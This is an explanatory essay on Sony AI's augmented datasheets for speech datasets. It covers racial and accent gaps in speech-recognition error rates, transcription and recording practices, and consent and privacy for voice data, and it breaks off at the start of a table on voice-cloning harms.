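# Sony AI's augmented datasheets for speech datasets and the ethics of speech data

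## Why Sony AI studied speech data

An augmented datasheet for a speech dataset is a form on which the makers of a collection of voice recordings state who speaks, how they recorded and transcribed the speech, and what the speakers agreed to. Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023) proposed 28 questions for this form in *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*, a paper at FAccT, a yearly conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Most of the team worked at Sony AI, a research company that Sony Group set up in April 2020. Two were at Cornell University, including Allison Koenecke, who had earlier led a much-cited study measuring how badly commercial speech recognition served Black Americans. That study is a large part of why Sony AI looked at speech.

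### How software learns from recordings

A speech dataset usually contains recordings, transcripts and metadata, which are facts about the speaker or recording, such as age, dialect or type of microphone. Developers use it to train or test speech recognition, the software that turns spoken words into text. During training, the software predicts the words in a recording. A program then compares the prediction with the transcript and adjusts the software's internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly closer. If the transcriber misheard a word, the software learns from that mistake too. Accuracy in real use also depends heavily on how closely the voices resemble those in the training recordings.

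How closely speech recordings resemble the speech a system will encounter depends partly on what the speakers were doing. In read speech, people read a text aloud, and they tend to articulate carefully and sound rather formal. In spontaneous speech, they talk in their own words, alone or in conversation. Audiobooks are a cheap source of read speech, but a system trained only on them gets few examples of the clipped and half-finished words in ordinary talk.

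Speakers of the same language can also differ in accent and dialect. An accent is a difference in pronunciation and rhythm, as in French-accented Spanish. A dialect also differs in grammar and vocabulary. For example, a speaker of African American Vernacular English may say "he a pastor" where standard English has "he's a pastor". The distinction is loose, and linguists still argue about it. Texan English, for instance, counts as both an accent and a dialect. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues use "linguistic subpopulation" for people who share a language, accent, dialect or variety, or whose speech is impaired or atypical.

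### Word error rate and the 2020 study

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate. A person writes out a reference transcript of what the speaker said, and a program counts the fewest single-word changes that separate the machine's version from it:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the machine substituted, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose someone says "she left her keys on the kitchen table", which is eight words, and the machine writes "she left the keys on kitchen table top". It substituted "the" for "her", left out the "the" before "kitchen" and inserted "top", so the rate is (1 + 1 + 1)/8, or 37.5%. The measure is crude, because a missing "not" counts the same as a missing "the", and a machine that inserts enough words can score above 100%.

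Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, used it to compare five commercial systems, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They drew on existing interviews that linguists had recorded with 73 Black speakers in North Carolina, New York state and Washington, DC, and 42 white speakers in California. They cut the recordings into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee talks, then matched the snippets across the two groups by length and by the speaker's age and gender. This left 2,141 snippets per group, 19.8 hours in all.

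The five systems' average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%. The averages arguably understate the practical difference. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is useless, then 23% of the Black speakers' snippets had useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

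Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the likely cause of the higher error rates for Black speakers was too little audio from them in training. They first checked vocabulary, but the systems could produce 98 to 99% of the words in both groups' speech. The part of a recognition system that predicts which word comes next does not seem to explain the errors either. The researchers could not inspect the companies' own predictors, so they used public language models as stand-ins, and Black speakers' word sequences were slightly easier for those models to predict on average. The remaining explanation was the sound of the speech. On 206 matched phrases with identical wording, such as "and then a lot of the", error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers. The inference by elimination is sensible, though nobody on the team had seen the training data.

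One weakness was that all the white speakers were from California and none of the Black speakers were. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using only speakers from the Pacific Northwest. Across systems from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM, the error rate averaged 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican American speakers. IBM's system showed no gap between white and African American speakers. The study helps answer the objection about region, but it had only four speakers per group, reading word lists, and its tests date from 2022, so it provides little evidence about current products.

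### Error gaps in 2026

The best evidence on newer systems comes from *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models that anyone can download on about 43,000 short recordings. In Fair-Speech, one of its two main datasets, Americans of different ethnicities read the same sentences. The other, Common Voice, contains recordings from volunteers who report their own accents. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine models, five of which are shown in the table.

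| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | US accent | Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 16.4% | 25.2% |
| Whisper-small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 11.5% | 17.6% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 7.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 10.6% | 12.9% |

(The first two columns of figures come from Fair-Speech, the last two from Common Voice.)

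Whether this counts as progress depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. In 2020, the error rate for Black speakers was 16 percentage points higher than for white speakers, or a little under twice as high. For Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate of the nine models on Fair-Speech, the difference is under six points, but the error rate for Black speakers is three times as high because errors on white speakers have nearly vanished. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both figures, which seems right. Part of the fall since 2020 must also come from the test material, since prompted sentences are easier to transcribe than interviews.

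OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 has unusual results. Its error rates for Black and white speakers are statistically indistinguishable, but it does worse on Indian accents than a much smaller Whisper model. About half of its errors on those accents are insertions, or words that nobody said. For one sentence about an officer named Boyd, it produced "the 1st day of the 1st day of" over and over.

Closed commercial products have gaps as well. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports results for two speech-to-speech models, which take a spoken question and answer aloud, one of them OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2. Both models answered about 94% of comprehension questions correctly when the voice was General American. With Mandarin-accented voices, accuracy was 5.7 points lower for one model and 4.8 points lower for the other. The test voices appear to be synthetic, and the score measures answers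 rather than transcripts, so these figures are not directly comparable with word error rates. They are still evidence that the problem did not end with the systems of 2020.

### The original datasheet

If thin training data is part of the cause, a developer choosing a dataset needs to know whose voices are in it. Machine learning had no standard way to document this. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) adapted one from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Creators complete the datasheet by answering questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is fit for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. They have to state, for example, who paid for the work and whether the people in the data knew about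 the collection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations refuse to register any training dataset that lacks a datasheet. But Gebru and colleagues wrote their questions for every kind of data, including photographs and spreadsheets, so the questions don't specifically cover dialect, background noise or the training of transcribers.

### Speech at the AI Ethics Flagship

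Sony AI calls its main research programmes flagships. The fourth, on ethics, began in May 2021 under Alice Xiang, a lawyer and statistician who came from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. In Sony AI's *Launching our AI Ethics Research Flagship* (2021), Xiang promised research on problems facing Sony's product teams. Her list of the teams' fields included image sensing, cameras, games, music, pictures and finance, but not speech.

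Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues begin their case for the work with the unequal error rates in speech recognition and the settings where a bad transcript could hurt someone. Employers screen job applicants by their recorded speech, doctors use speech recognition to take notes on patients, and prisons use it to monitor inmates' phone calls. The paper mostly infers the harms in these examples from the error gap, and it cites no count of applicants rejected or prisoners mistreated because of a faulty transcript. Papakyriakopoulos's 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which has the same title, also puts the doubled error rates from the 2020 study near the top.

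The team also cited a gap in the literature as a reason. Guidelines existed for datasets that test speaker verification (software that checks whether a voice belongs to a given person), but the team found no work on the decisions that creators of speech datasets face and how to document them. *TEDI*, a later Sony AI paper by Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025), adds that the voice is a biometric marker that can reveal identity, health and emotional state, and that few studies had looked at the ethics of voice data.

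Sony's own accounts of the datasheet paper don't explain why Sony in particular did the work. The reason was probably the interests of the people involved. Papakyriakopoulos's profile listed the ethics of spoken and written language technology as his field. Koenecke, the co-principal investigator with Xiang, had worked on the 2020 study. Wiebke Hutiri, who joined Sony AI later, had already won a Mozilla award for work on fairness in voice technologies, according to Sony AI's *Wiebke Hutiri* profile. Sony may also have had a business motive, since its film, games and music businesses give it reason to care about voices, but this is a guess. Its only public argument along those lines, Sony AI's *Not My Voice!* (2024), came a year after the datasheet paper and concerns speech generators, software that produces artificial speech, and the cloning of actors' voices.

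The flagship did much less research on speech than on computer vision. In the interview *Sights on AI* (Sony AI, 2024), Xiang said its research so far was "specifically within the domain of computer vision", and added that the group had started to explore the harms of speech generators. The interview does not mention the datasheet paper, which Xiang had co-led. A January retrospective (Sony AI, 2025) covers skin colour, image labelling and human pose detection, but names no speech paper. The projects featured on the flagship's web page also concern images, and the first listed is FHIBE, a set of photographs of consenting people.

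### The argument over scraped speech

The group's first speech paper, *Considerations for Ethical Speech Recognition Datasets* (Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2023), was a three-page companion to a talk at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, in early 2023. It drew on a review of over 100 open speech datasets. Most contained the dominant variety of a language and left out the dialects and accents of other groups. Ages and genders were badly unbalanced or missing. Very few datasets included people who stutter or whose speech is slurred by illness, and much of the content came from unusual sources such as Bible readings and parliamentary debates. The paper uses phrases such as "the majority" and "very few" instead of counts, so readers can tell how the datasets are skewed but not by how much.

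An obvious remedy is to gather recordings automatically from the internet. Scraped speech is more likely to include many accents, languages and styles because so many people post recordings. Scraping is also a cheap way to collect speech on a scale that is hard to reach by recruiting speakers. The datasheet paper cites a suggestion from Mozilla, which runs Common Voice, that a production system ideally needs 10,000 hours of checked speech per language.

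Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang first object that the transcripts are unreliable. Captions found online are of unknown quality, machine transcripts contain the software's errors, and hired transcribers may not know the dialect. The last problem also applies to recordings that a team commissions, but a team can find transcribers who know the dialect for 50 hours of speech, which it cannot do for hundreds of thousands of hours.

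Sony AI's researchers also object that scraped speech datasets stay unbalanced and opaque. Nobody knows who is speaking, so when a model fails on some group, nobody can trace the failure to the data. And scraping may violate the speakers' privacy, even where it is legal, and expose them to risks no one has told them about.

The 2026 measurements give some support to the advocates of scraping on breadth. Wav2Vec2-large, whose transcribed training data was 960 hours of audiobooks, had an error rate of 41.6% on Black speakers. Whisper-small, a model of similar size from a family trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, much of it scraped, had an error rate of 18.6%. The models' designs also differ, so the data can't explain the whole gap, but it probably explains some of it.

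Whisper's trouble with Indian accents, on the other hand, is a fairly clear example of the problem with opacity. Indian English may have been scarce or poorly captioned in the training data, or the fault may lie mainly in the model's design. The mid-sized Whisper's much better result (13.2%) suggests the design is at fault, but outsiders can't be sure without a record of the speakers.

The privacy objection would hold even if a model served every accent equally well, because the model would still rely on the voices of people who had no say. Speakers of rarer dialects, who stand to gain most from scraping, are also among those whose voices are taken. The datasheet paper cites findings that under 20 hours of speech in a new language can significantly reduce an already trained model's errors. A team can collect 20 hours with consent, but this solves only part of the problem, since the large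 model underneath would most likely still have learned from scraped recordings. Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang ask for more careful thought about which data developers use rather than a ban, and their evidence supports little more than that.

In place of indiscriminate collection they recommend five practices:

- Situated data collection: match the speakers, recording devices and surroundings to the people who will use the product, and record these properties in the metadata.
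- Sociotechnical design: settle the technical, ethical and political requirements of the application first, including how its users' demographics map onto accents and dialects, and design the dataset from there.
- Reflexive transcribing: choose transcribers who share the speakers' background, or report that they do not.
- Consent, privacy and respect for data subjects (the people whose voices or details are in the dataset): get signed consent for stated uses, protect speakers from re-identification, delete their data on request and pay them.
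- Benevolent deployment: license the data in a way that rules out surveillance and biometric identification.

The WSDM paper argues that these practices would make speech recognition much better as well as fairer, but it does not test any of them or estimate their costs. Two of the five also conflict, because detailed metadata about age, dialect and impairment lets a developer find out whom a system fails but also makes speakers easier to identify. In the 2021 launch announcement, Xiang had described the same conflict between auditing software for bias and protecting the people in the data. The paper leaves each dataset's creators to resolve it and gives them no set form for telling later users what they decided.

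## How the datasheet describes speakers, recordings and transcripts

The FAccT paper provided a fixed set of questions a few months later. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues based them on two reviews, one of existing speech datasets and one of research papers about bias and diversity in speech technology.

### How the team wrote the questions

The team searched three online repositories (Papers with Code, Hugging Face and OpenSLR) for the word "speech" and found 432 datasets. After removing duplicates and misfiled entries, they reviewed the remaining 220 for good practice and common failings. They then coded a random sample of 100 of these for 26 properties, including the number of speakers, the criterion for classifying accents, the recording equipment and whether the dataset had a datasheet.

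For the other review, they collected 1,415 papers that mention speech along with bias, accent, diversity, dialect or fairness. They picked 335 to examine based on the abstracts, and studied 178 closely after setting aside papers on purely technical ways to make models more robust. They sorted the problems and good practices from both reviews under the headings of the original datasheet and wrote speech-specific questions for each heading. They did not recruit dataset creators to test drafts, and they acknowledge that a team of mostly researchers has a limited view.

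Fewer than 10% of the datasets had a balance of genders and ages, and only 3% included non-binary speakers. The team doesn't specify whether these percentages refer to all 220 datasets or to the random 100. Three percent would be six or seven of the 220, or three of the 100. Papakyriakopoulos writes "less than a handful" in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, so three is more likely. The 10% figure is probably also based on the random 100, because balance was one of the coded properties.

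The resulting form has 28 added questions:

| Part of the datasheet | Added questions | Example of what creators report |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | How they chose which groups to record |
| Composition | 10 | Hours of speech, speakers and words |
| Collection | 5 | Microphones and recording environment |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 6 | Transcribers' training |
| Uses, distribution and maintenance | 4 | Whether a sample represents the full dataset |

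The template mixes the 28 added questions with the original ones. For example, creators give the number of items in the dataset and soon afterwards the hours of speech they collected. The form has 87 entries, seven of which are spaces for other comments. Some entries overlap. Creators describe the distribution of linguistic subpopulations in one entry and that of subpopulations such as age and gender in another, 16 entries later. Three of the added questions cover consent to metadata, redaction and signed agreements. The other 25 are about the speakers, the speech, the recordings and the transcripts.

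### Speakers and dialects

Creators explain in the datasheet how they decided which linguistic subpopulations to focus on. Without this explanation, a developer can't tell whether a dialect was left out deliberately or by mistake. Which groups to include depends on the dataset's purpose. A dataset for auditing a commercial product should cover the accents, genders and races of the product's customers, while one for preserving an endangered language may reasonably include only speakers of that language.

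Creators also define the groups and explain how they identified who belongs to each. The field has no settled way of doing this. In *Speaking of accent*, Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024) examined 22 papers from 2022 on accent and speech recognition and found that none explicitly defined accent or dialect. Ten papers sorted speakers by region or nationality, eight into native and non-native speakers, four by first language and two by race, and some used more than one method. These categories are not interchangeable. The nationality label "Indian English", for instance, covers first-language speakers of Hindi, Tamil and Bengali, whose English can sound quite different from one another's.

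Next, creators report how the speech is distributed among the groups. Without this information, developers can overlook high error rates for small groups because they barely change the average. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 29 of the 1,800 transcribed hours in VoxPopuli, a multilingual dataset of European Parliament recordings, are accented English. If a system got 20% of the words wrong in those 29 hours and 10% wrong everywhere else, its overall error rate would be about 10.2%, and a developer would not notice the problem. Meta's developers tested their MMS model on Common Voice as a whole, so their result has the same weakness. Datasets without accent labels can't be used to compare error rates across accents, which is partly why Metzger and colleagues used only four of the 39 datasets they considered for their own tests.

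The datasheet asks dataset creators only to describe these proportions, and sets no threshold to meet. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues say that requiring demographic parity in every dataset would penalise researchers who produce important data that takes a lot of time and labour to collect. Such a requirement would fall hardest on small teams recording rare languages, since a linguist who records the last forty speakers of a language, most of them over 70, cannot balance their ages.

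That is a good answer for the form itself. But the team's finding that fewer than 10% of datasets are balanced is a poor measure of negligence, because it groups rare-language projects with large English datasets, whose creators had far less excuse. The form is also as long for a five-hour dataset as for a five-thousand-hour one, and the team offers no shorter version for small projects.

The remaining question about speakers concerns code-switching, or moving between languages or varieties, as in "quiero ir al mall next Tuesday". Words in another language are a major source of recognition errors. Speakers often don't notice that they are switching, so dataset creators have to listen for it and label it themselves. Labelling takes extra work when the languages use different scripts, as in TALCS, a dataset of mixed Mandarin and English.

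### Amount and content of the speech

Creators report how many hours they collected and how many they kept, and explain any difference. ParliamentParla's creators, for example, selected segments of parliamentary speech to get a diverse vocabulary. Someone who didn't know this might mistake the dataset for an ordinary sample of debate.

Creators give the number of hours, speakers and words in the speech they kept, broken down by type of speech where that makes sense. Hours alone can mislead, because a hundred hours from one narrator may be ideal for a single-voice speech generator but give a recognition system almost no examples of how people differ. Vocabulary matters because a word the software wasn't trained on often causes errors in the surrounding words too.

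To help developers judge whether the content suits their purpose, creators report whether the speech is read or spontaneous, whether it is limited to particular topics, whether it includes emotional material that changes people's pitch or tone, and whether images or video come with it. Air traffic control recordings, for instance, are full of jargon that general-purpose systems rarely encounter. A system trained only on calm voices will probably do worse with an angry caller. The creators of a Turkish dataset on bipolar disorder included video because they wanted software to judge patients' emotional states from their appearance as well as their voices.

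Creators also consider whether the dataset's name describes it accurately. Developers often combine many datasets, and a name such as "IISc-MILE Tamil ASR Corpus" lets them identify the language and purpose (ASR stands for automatic speech recognition).

One question in the datasheet is whether the content meets users' needs or results in "symbolic violence", the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for non-physical harm that comes from differences in power between social groups. In a speech dataset, this could mean having people from a colonised community read aloud from the Bible or from a novel with colonialist themes. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues advise against such texts in some communities and recommend vocabulary and topics from the speakers' daily lives.

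The concern is reasonable, but the question is hard to use. It combines usefulness and harm, and few creators will write that their own dataset is a form of violence. Religious recordings are also among the few large sources of speech in many small languages, so avoiding them may leave little data. A plainer question about who chose the texts, and whether speakers could refuse them, would probably get more informative answers.

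Finally, creators disclose whether researchers can request non-public parts of the data, whether a sample is available, and how well that sample represents the full dataset. If the sample has only mainstream accents and the full dataset is more varied, a developer who tries the sample first will misjudge both the data and the likely error rates.

### Recording conditions

Dataset creators state whether they made new recordings, conducted interviews or downloaded existing speech, and whether they used the same equipment and settings throughout. Speech generators benefit from a high sampling rate (the number of times per second that the equipment measures the sound). Differences in equipment can also be mistaken for differences between people. If one group used laboratory microphones and another used cheap phones, a developer may blame the second group's accent for errors that the phones caused.

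For interviews, creators report whether the interviewers consistently asked "fair and neutral" questions, meaning respectful, open-ended ones that don't push people towards an answer. The choice of interviewer can matter as much as the wording. CORAAL, the Corpus of Regional African American Language, used interviewers who spoke African American English, to make it less likely that either person would switch to another variety. People interviewed by someone who doesn't speak their dialect might use little of it in the recordings.

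Two questions cover whether the recordings contain background noise and whether the creators removed or adjusted any of it to make the recordings sound alike. Noise makes speech harder to recognise, but models trained on a wide range of noise tend to be more robust. Some creators add noise on purpose, so a developer needs to know which noise is original.

Noise is also connected with income. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite research that estimated higher noise levels where more residents had low socioeconomic status. One of those studies, by Casey and colleagues, also linked noise to linguistic isolation, meaning that nobody over 14 in a household speaks English "very well". Suppose a team collects recordings that volunteers make at home and discards the noisiest. If poorer volunteers live on louder streets, the filter will remove a larger share of their recordings, even if the team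 never considers income.

This evidence is about where people live, and the paper does not measure how many poorer speakers a noise filter removes. The direct effect of noise on accuracy can also be small. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial services on interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Louder noise raised error rates, but its effect was orders of magnitude smaller than that of aphasia. The interviews were probably quieter than a kitchen or a bus, so noise may matter more elsewhere. For fairly clean recordings, though, the better reason to document noise removal is that it can change who is left in the dataset.

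### Transcription

Creators report how much of the speech has transcripts. Transcribing by hand is expensive, so some use existing speech recognition software despite its errors. Creators who hired transcribers describe their training and how well they knew the vocabulary, dialects and accents in the recordings.

The last point matters because transcribers can "correct" grammar that was never wrong. Suppose a speaker of African American Vernacular English says "she don't know where he at", which is six words. A transcriber who doesn't know the dialect writes "she doesn't know where he's at", and this becomes the reference transcript. One system transcribes the speaker exactly, and another makes the same changes as the transcriber. Their word error rates would be:

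| Machine transcript | Against the "corrected" reference | Against an accurate reference |
|---|---|---|
| she don't know where he at | 33% | 0% |
| she doesn't know where he's at | 0% | 33% |

Scored against the faulty reference transcript, the system that transcribed the speaker correctly is marked as making two errors in six words, while the system that rewrote the sentence gets a perfect score. Software trained on such transcripts will also learn to rewrite the dialect.

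Errors in reference transcripts are common enough to affect results. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite Wirth and Peinl's analysis of German speech recognition, which traced more than 15% of errors to flawed reference transcripts. In *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024) compared four human transcripts of the same 10 hours of African American English from CORAAL. Researchers who knew the dialect produced one, and commercial transcription services produced the other three. When they scored one human transcript against another, the error rate was between 10% and 20%. A speech recognition system's error rate could shift by about 5% depending on which human transcript they used as the reference.

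Heuser and colleagues found that choices about whether to keep filler words, repetitions and false starts caused more of the disagreement than dialect grammar, which came second. They also suspect that some transcribers were making the dialect more standard. One service, Rev, instructed transcribers in its style guide to follow English grammar conventions while "maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", but those two aims conflict whenever a dialect has its own grammar.

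Creators answer a question in the datasheet about their transcription conventions, including how they treated unfinished words, fillers, swearing and hate speech. These conventions can differ even between datasets from the same organisation. Two Korean government datasets both give a standard spelling and a phonetic one when a speaker pronounces a word unusually, but they put them in opposite orders. A developer who combines the datasets therefore has to process them separately.

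Transcription conventions can also affect which system performs best. In the aphasia study, Mei and colleagues found that OpenAI's Whisper performed better than Amazon's service when they cleaned the transcripts lightly, but worse when they also removed fillers, word fragments and repetitions. All six people with aphasia who answered a question about their preferences chose the most heavily cleaned version over more literal ones, because it was closest to what they had meant to say. The group is very small, but their answers are a reason to document the convention rather than prescribe one for everybody.

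The other transcription questions are more technical:

- Consistency: creators report how often transcribers agreed with each other and how they checked the results. This matters most for subjective labels such as emotion.
- Software: they name the tools they used and state whether the transcripts include timestamps and are aligned with the audio. A wrong timestamp can cut off a word or attach part of the next sentence.
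- Extra coding: they describe any further labels. The Hong Kong Corpus of Spoken English, for example, marks intonation, which is common in linguistics but rare in datasets for training software.

### A trial on five datasets

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues then tried to answer the speech-specific questions for five popular datasets, using what the creators had disclosed. The datasets were CORAAL, Common Voice, VoxPopuli, LibriSpeech (about 1,000 hours of audiobooks) and WHAM, which adds background noise to speech so developers can test software that separates voices.

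The team could identify the recorded hours for all five datasets, although the figure in the Common Voice paper was out of date because volunteers keep adding recordings. They judged the names of CORAAL, Common Voice and WHAM accurate, and those of LibriSpeech and VoxPopuli less clear. CORAAL's creators had explained precisely why they chose their speakers, while others had said only that they wanted an English or a multilingual dataset.

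Many other answers were missing. None of the five datasets had documentation on emotional or sensitive speech, though audiobooks and parliamentary debates can easily contain it. The team found no exact description of the recording equipment for VoxPopuli, Common Voice or LibriSpeech. VoxPopuli's creators had not explained how they chose among the available parliamentary recordings or how they trained their transcribers. Common Voice took sentences from Wikipedia, but the team found nothing on whether any of these sentences might harm the people reading them aloud.

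The team concluded that only a dataset's creators can answer many of the questions, which is a good argument for filling in the form while they are making the dataset. The trial is weaker evidence that the form is practical, because the people who filled it in had also written it. Their experience doesn't show whether other creators would understand the questions or find the time to answer them.

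Three of the datasets define accented speech in incompatible ways. Common Voice lets speakers describe their own accents in a free-text field. VoxPopuli uses the speaker's country of origin. LibriSpeech relies on how accurately a recognition system for standard English transcribes the recording. A woman who was born in Poland and has lived in Dublin since she was five might call her accent Irish in Common Voice. VoxPopuli would label it Polish, and her label in LibriSpeech would depend on how accurately the system transcribed her speech.

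Self-description respects how people see themselves, but Reid and Williams found in *Common Voice and accent choice* (2023) that contributors describe their accents so differently that the answers are hard to group. Country of origin is easy to record but can give the wrong accent. LibriSpeech's method is the least suitable for studying bias. It counts speakers as accented when the software makes many mistakes on them, so a later finding that software does worse on accented speakers would be true almost by definition. A hoarse voice or a bad microphone could also put someone in the accented group.

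## Consent, privacy and permitted uses of a voice

The three remaining questions the team added to the datasheet are about consent and privacy, which are harder to secure for recordings than for most personal data. Once a hospital deletes the names from a table of blood pressures, the numbers rarely identify anyone, but a patient's sister will still recognise the voice in an unnamed recording, and software can match it to another recording of the same person. The recording may also reveal that the speaker is frightened or has had a stroke.

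Software can disguise a voice, but Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues warn that this has had limited success and can make the speech much worse. They prefer redaction, cutting out the passages that contain private information. Researchers use "redaction", "anonymisation" and "de-identification" interchangeably, so creators who call a dataset anonymised may have disguised the voices, cut out a few passages or only left the speakers' names off the files.

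### One speaker and the datasheet

Suppose Ruth, whose speech has been slurred since a stroke, spends two hours talking to a university team that is making a speech dataset. The original datasheet already covers the basics of her consent. The team reports whether it told her about the collection and whether she agreed to it, and reproduces the exact wording of the notice and the consent form. The wording matters because "for any purpose" permits far more than "for research". The team also reports whether Ruth can later withdraw her consent, entirely or for certain uses, and how.

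Ruth might happily let strangers hear her stories about the number 9 bus but not read her medical history. The augmented datasheet therefore includes a question about whether speakers consented to the release of their metadata, and whether the metadata includes sensitive details such as disability. Datasets of impaired speech can list the cause of the impairment, when it began, other disorders and surgery. Some include scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking, because developers want software to predict the score from the voice. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues also recommend letting speakers describe themselves, since a wrong label can hurt the speaker and distort later tests for bias.

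Speakers may mention personal details in a recording, such as a daughter's full name or the clinic they visit. One question added in the augmented datasheets is whether the dataset's creators removed such details from the transcript, the audio or both. Creators often redact only the transcript, which protects very little because anyone can recover the words by listening to the recording or running speech recognition on it. CORAAL's creators redacted both the transcript and the audio.

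Of the five datasets in the team's trial, only CORAAL had clearly specified redactions. It consists of personal interviews, which probably contain far more that needs removing than audiobooks, parliamentary speeches or Wikipedia sentences do. Informed consent can also reduce the need for redaction, because speakers who know beforehand that a recording may become public can leave out private details.

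The last of the three questions is whether creators provide other documentation, such as the agreements they signed with speakers. Publishing Ruth's signed copy would reveal her name, so it is more sensible to publish a blank form. A developer can then check whether the creators' summary matches what the speakers read.

A datasheet can be complete even if the team truthfully reports that it never told speakers about the dataset, gave them no way to withdraw and redacted nothing.

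### Disability labels

The conflict between testing for bias and protecting speakers is especially strong for disability labels. A developer needs Ruth's label to measure the error rate for speakers like her, but an employer or insurer could use it against her. Leaving out her disability hides less than leaving out her religion would, because anyone who plays the recording can hear that her speech is slurred. But the label also reveals her diagnosis and lets a program find her among thousands of speakers without anyone listening.

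A reasonable compromise is to publish the recordings and give the medical labels only to researchers who apply for them. Creators could instead keep the labels to themselves, run developers' systems on the recordings and report only the error rate for each group. That would probably protect Ruth best, but the creators would have to keep running these tests for years.

The English dataset in Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) has optional fields for age, gender and accent, but none for disability. This spares volunteers the risk, but it also means that developers can't use the dataset to check how well a system works for people like Ruth. Only 23% of the speakers gave an age and 22% a gender. Even these less sensitive labels can make a speaker easier to identify. Nine speakers, for example, have the accent label for the Falkland Islands and Saint Helena. All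 of a speaker's clips carry the same code, so anyone who recognises the speaker in one clip can find the rest.

### The WSDM paper's demands in practice

In the WSDM paper, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang ask dataset creators for more than disclosure. Creators can meet most of these demands while they hold the only copy of the data, but the demands are much harder to enforce once other people have copied the data or trained a model on it. Common Voice is a good test of the demands because it is large, open and made by volunteers. The English release of 30 March 2026 contains 3,766 hours of speech from 99,724 speakers. It is licensed under CC0, which has rights holders give up their copyright as far as the law allows.

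The demand that creators pay speakers in line with national labour policies is the easiest to enforce, because creators can pay before anyone copies the data. In some countries, though, the legal minimum is very low. At an assumed $15 an hour, Common Voice's recorded English speech would have cost about $56,000, plus much more for the time people spend on retakes and checking. That is modest for a dataset of this size, although sending small payments to nearly 100,000 people might cost more than the payments themselves.

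Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang want speakers to sign forms that describe the exact scope and context of the speech recognition applications. A form might permit dictation software for people with slurred speech, for example. One team building one product can meet this requirement, but the creators of a public dataset can't list every future application. Mozilla says Common Voice is intended for speech recognition and mentions language learning and language revitalisation as other possible uses, but the dataset's CC0 terms don't limit the purpose. Developers can also put a trained model to a new use without going back to the recordings.

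"Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making" recommends that licences for public datasets include safeguards against re-identification. Anyone who downloads Common Voice agrees not to try to identify the speakers, and Mozilla also forbids re-hosting or re-sharing the data. These bans are hard to reconcile with CC0, which allows unrestricted copying, and they probably bind only the person who downloads the data, as a contract. Someone who gets a copy elsewhere may not have agreed to them. Breaches are also hard to detect, since a person can compare two voices privately on a laptop.

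Mozilla Data Collective's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers the platform that now distributes Common Voice, states that a listener cannot reasonably link the released clips to any individual. That is plausible for a stranger who hears five seconds of a Wikipedia sentence. It is much less plausible for the Cypriot Greek dataset in Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 3.0* (2026), which has the same licence. A relative would probably recognise one of its speakers within seconds. Ten people gave over ten hours of answers to questions about their lives and opinions, and the published samples mention childhood pets, homework and visits to grandparents in the village.

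Creators should also delete a speaker's data on request. In the Digital Public Goods Alliance registry entry *MCV (Common Voice)*, Mozilla reports that it keeps a list of people who download the dataset so that it can ask them to delete someone's clips. It can't easily check that they did. Mozilla also promises to remove the username and email of a volunteer who deletes their account, but doesn't mention the recordings. Whether a speaker has a legal right to deletion depends on where they live.

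Deletion is even harder after training. Ruth's recordings would have slightly changed a huge number of values inside the model, and other speakers' recordings would have changed the same values. The surest way to remove her influence is to retrain the model without her recordings, which is expensive. Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang don't address this case.

"Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making" also calls on creators to restrict the use of their data for biometric identification and for malicious purposes such as surveillance. Common Voice's ban is narrower because it covers only identifying the people in the dataset. A company could still use their voices to train software that identifies other people, such as callers on a tapped phone line. A stricter licence would give creators grounds to object to such misuse, but they might never learn of it because surveillance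 agencies are unlikely to disclose their training data.

### Speech generators and the right of publicity

Speech generators add the risk that someone will clone a speaker's voice. For *Not My Voice!*, Sony AI researchers collected 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023 in which speech generators had caused or threatened harm. They used three public databases and an internal one, and sorted the harms by how the affected people were exposed to the system:

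| Exposure | Example |
|---|---|
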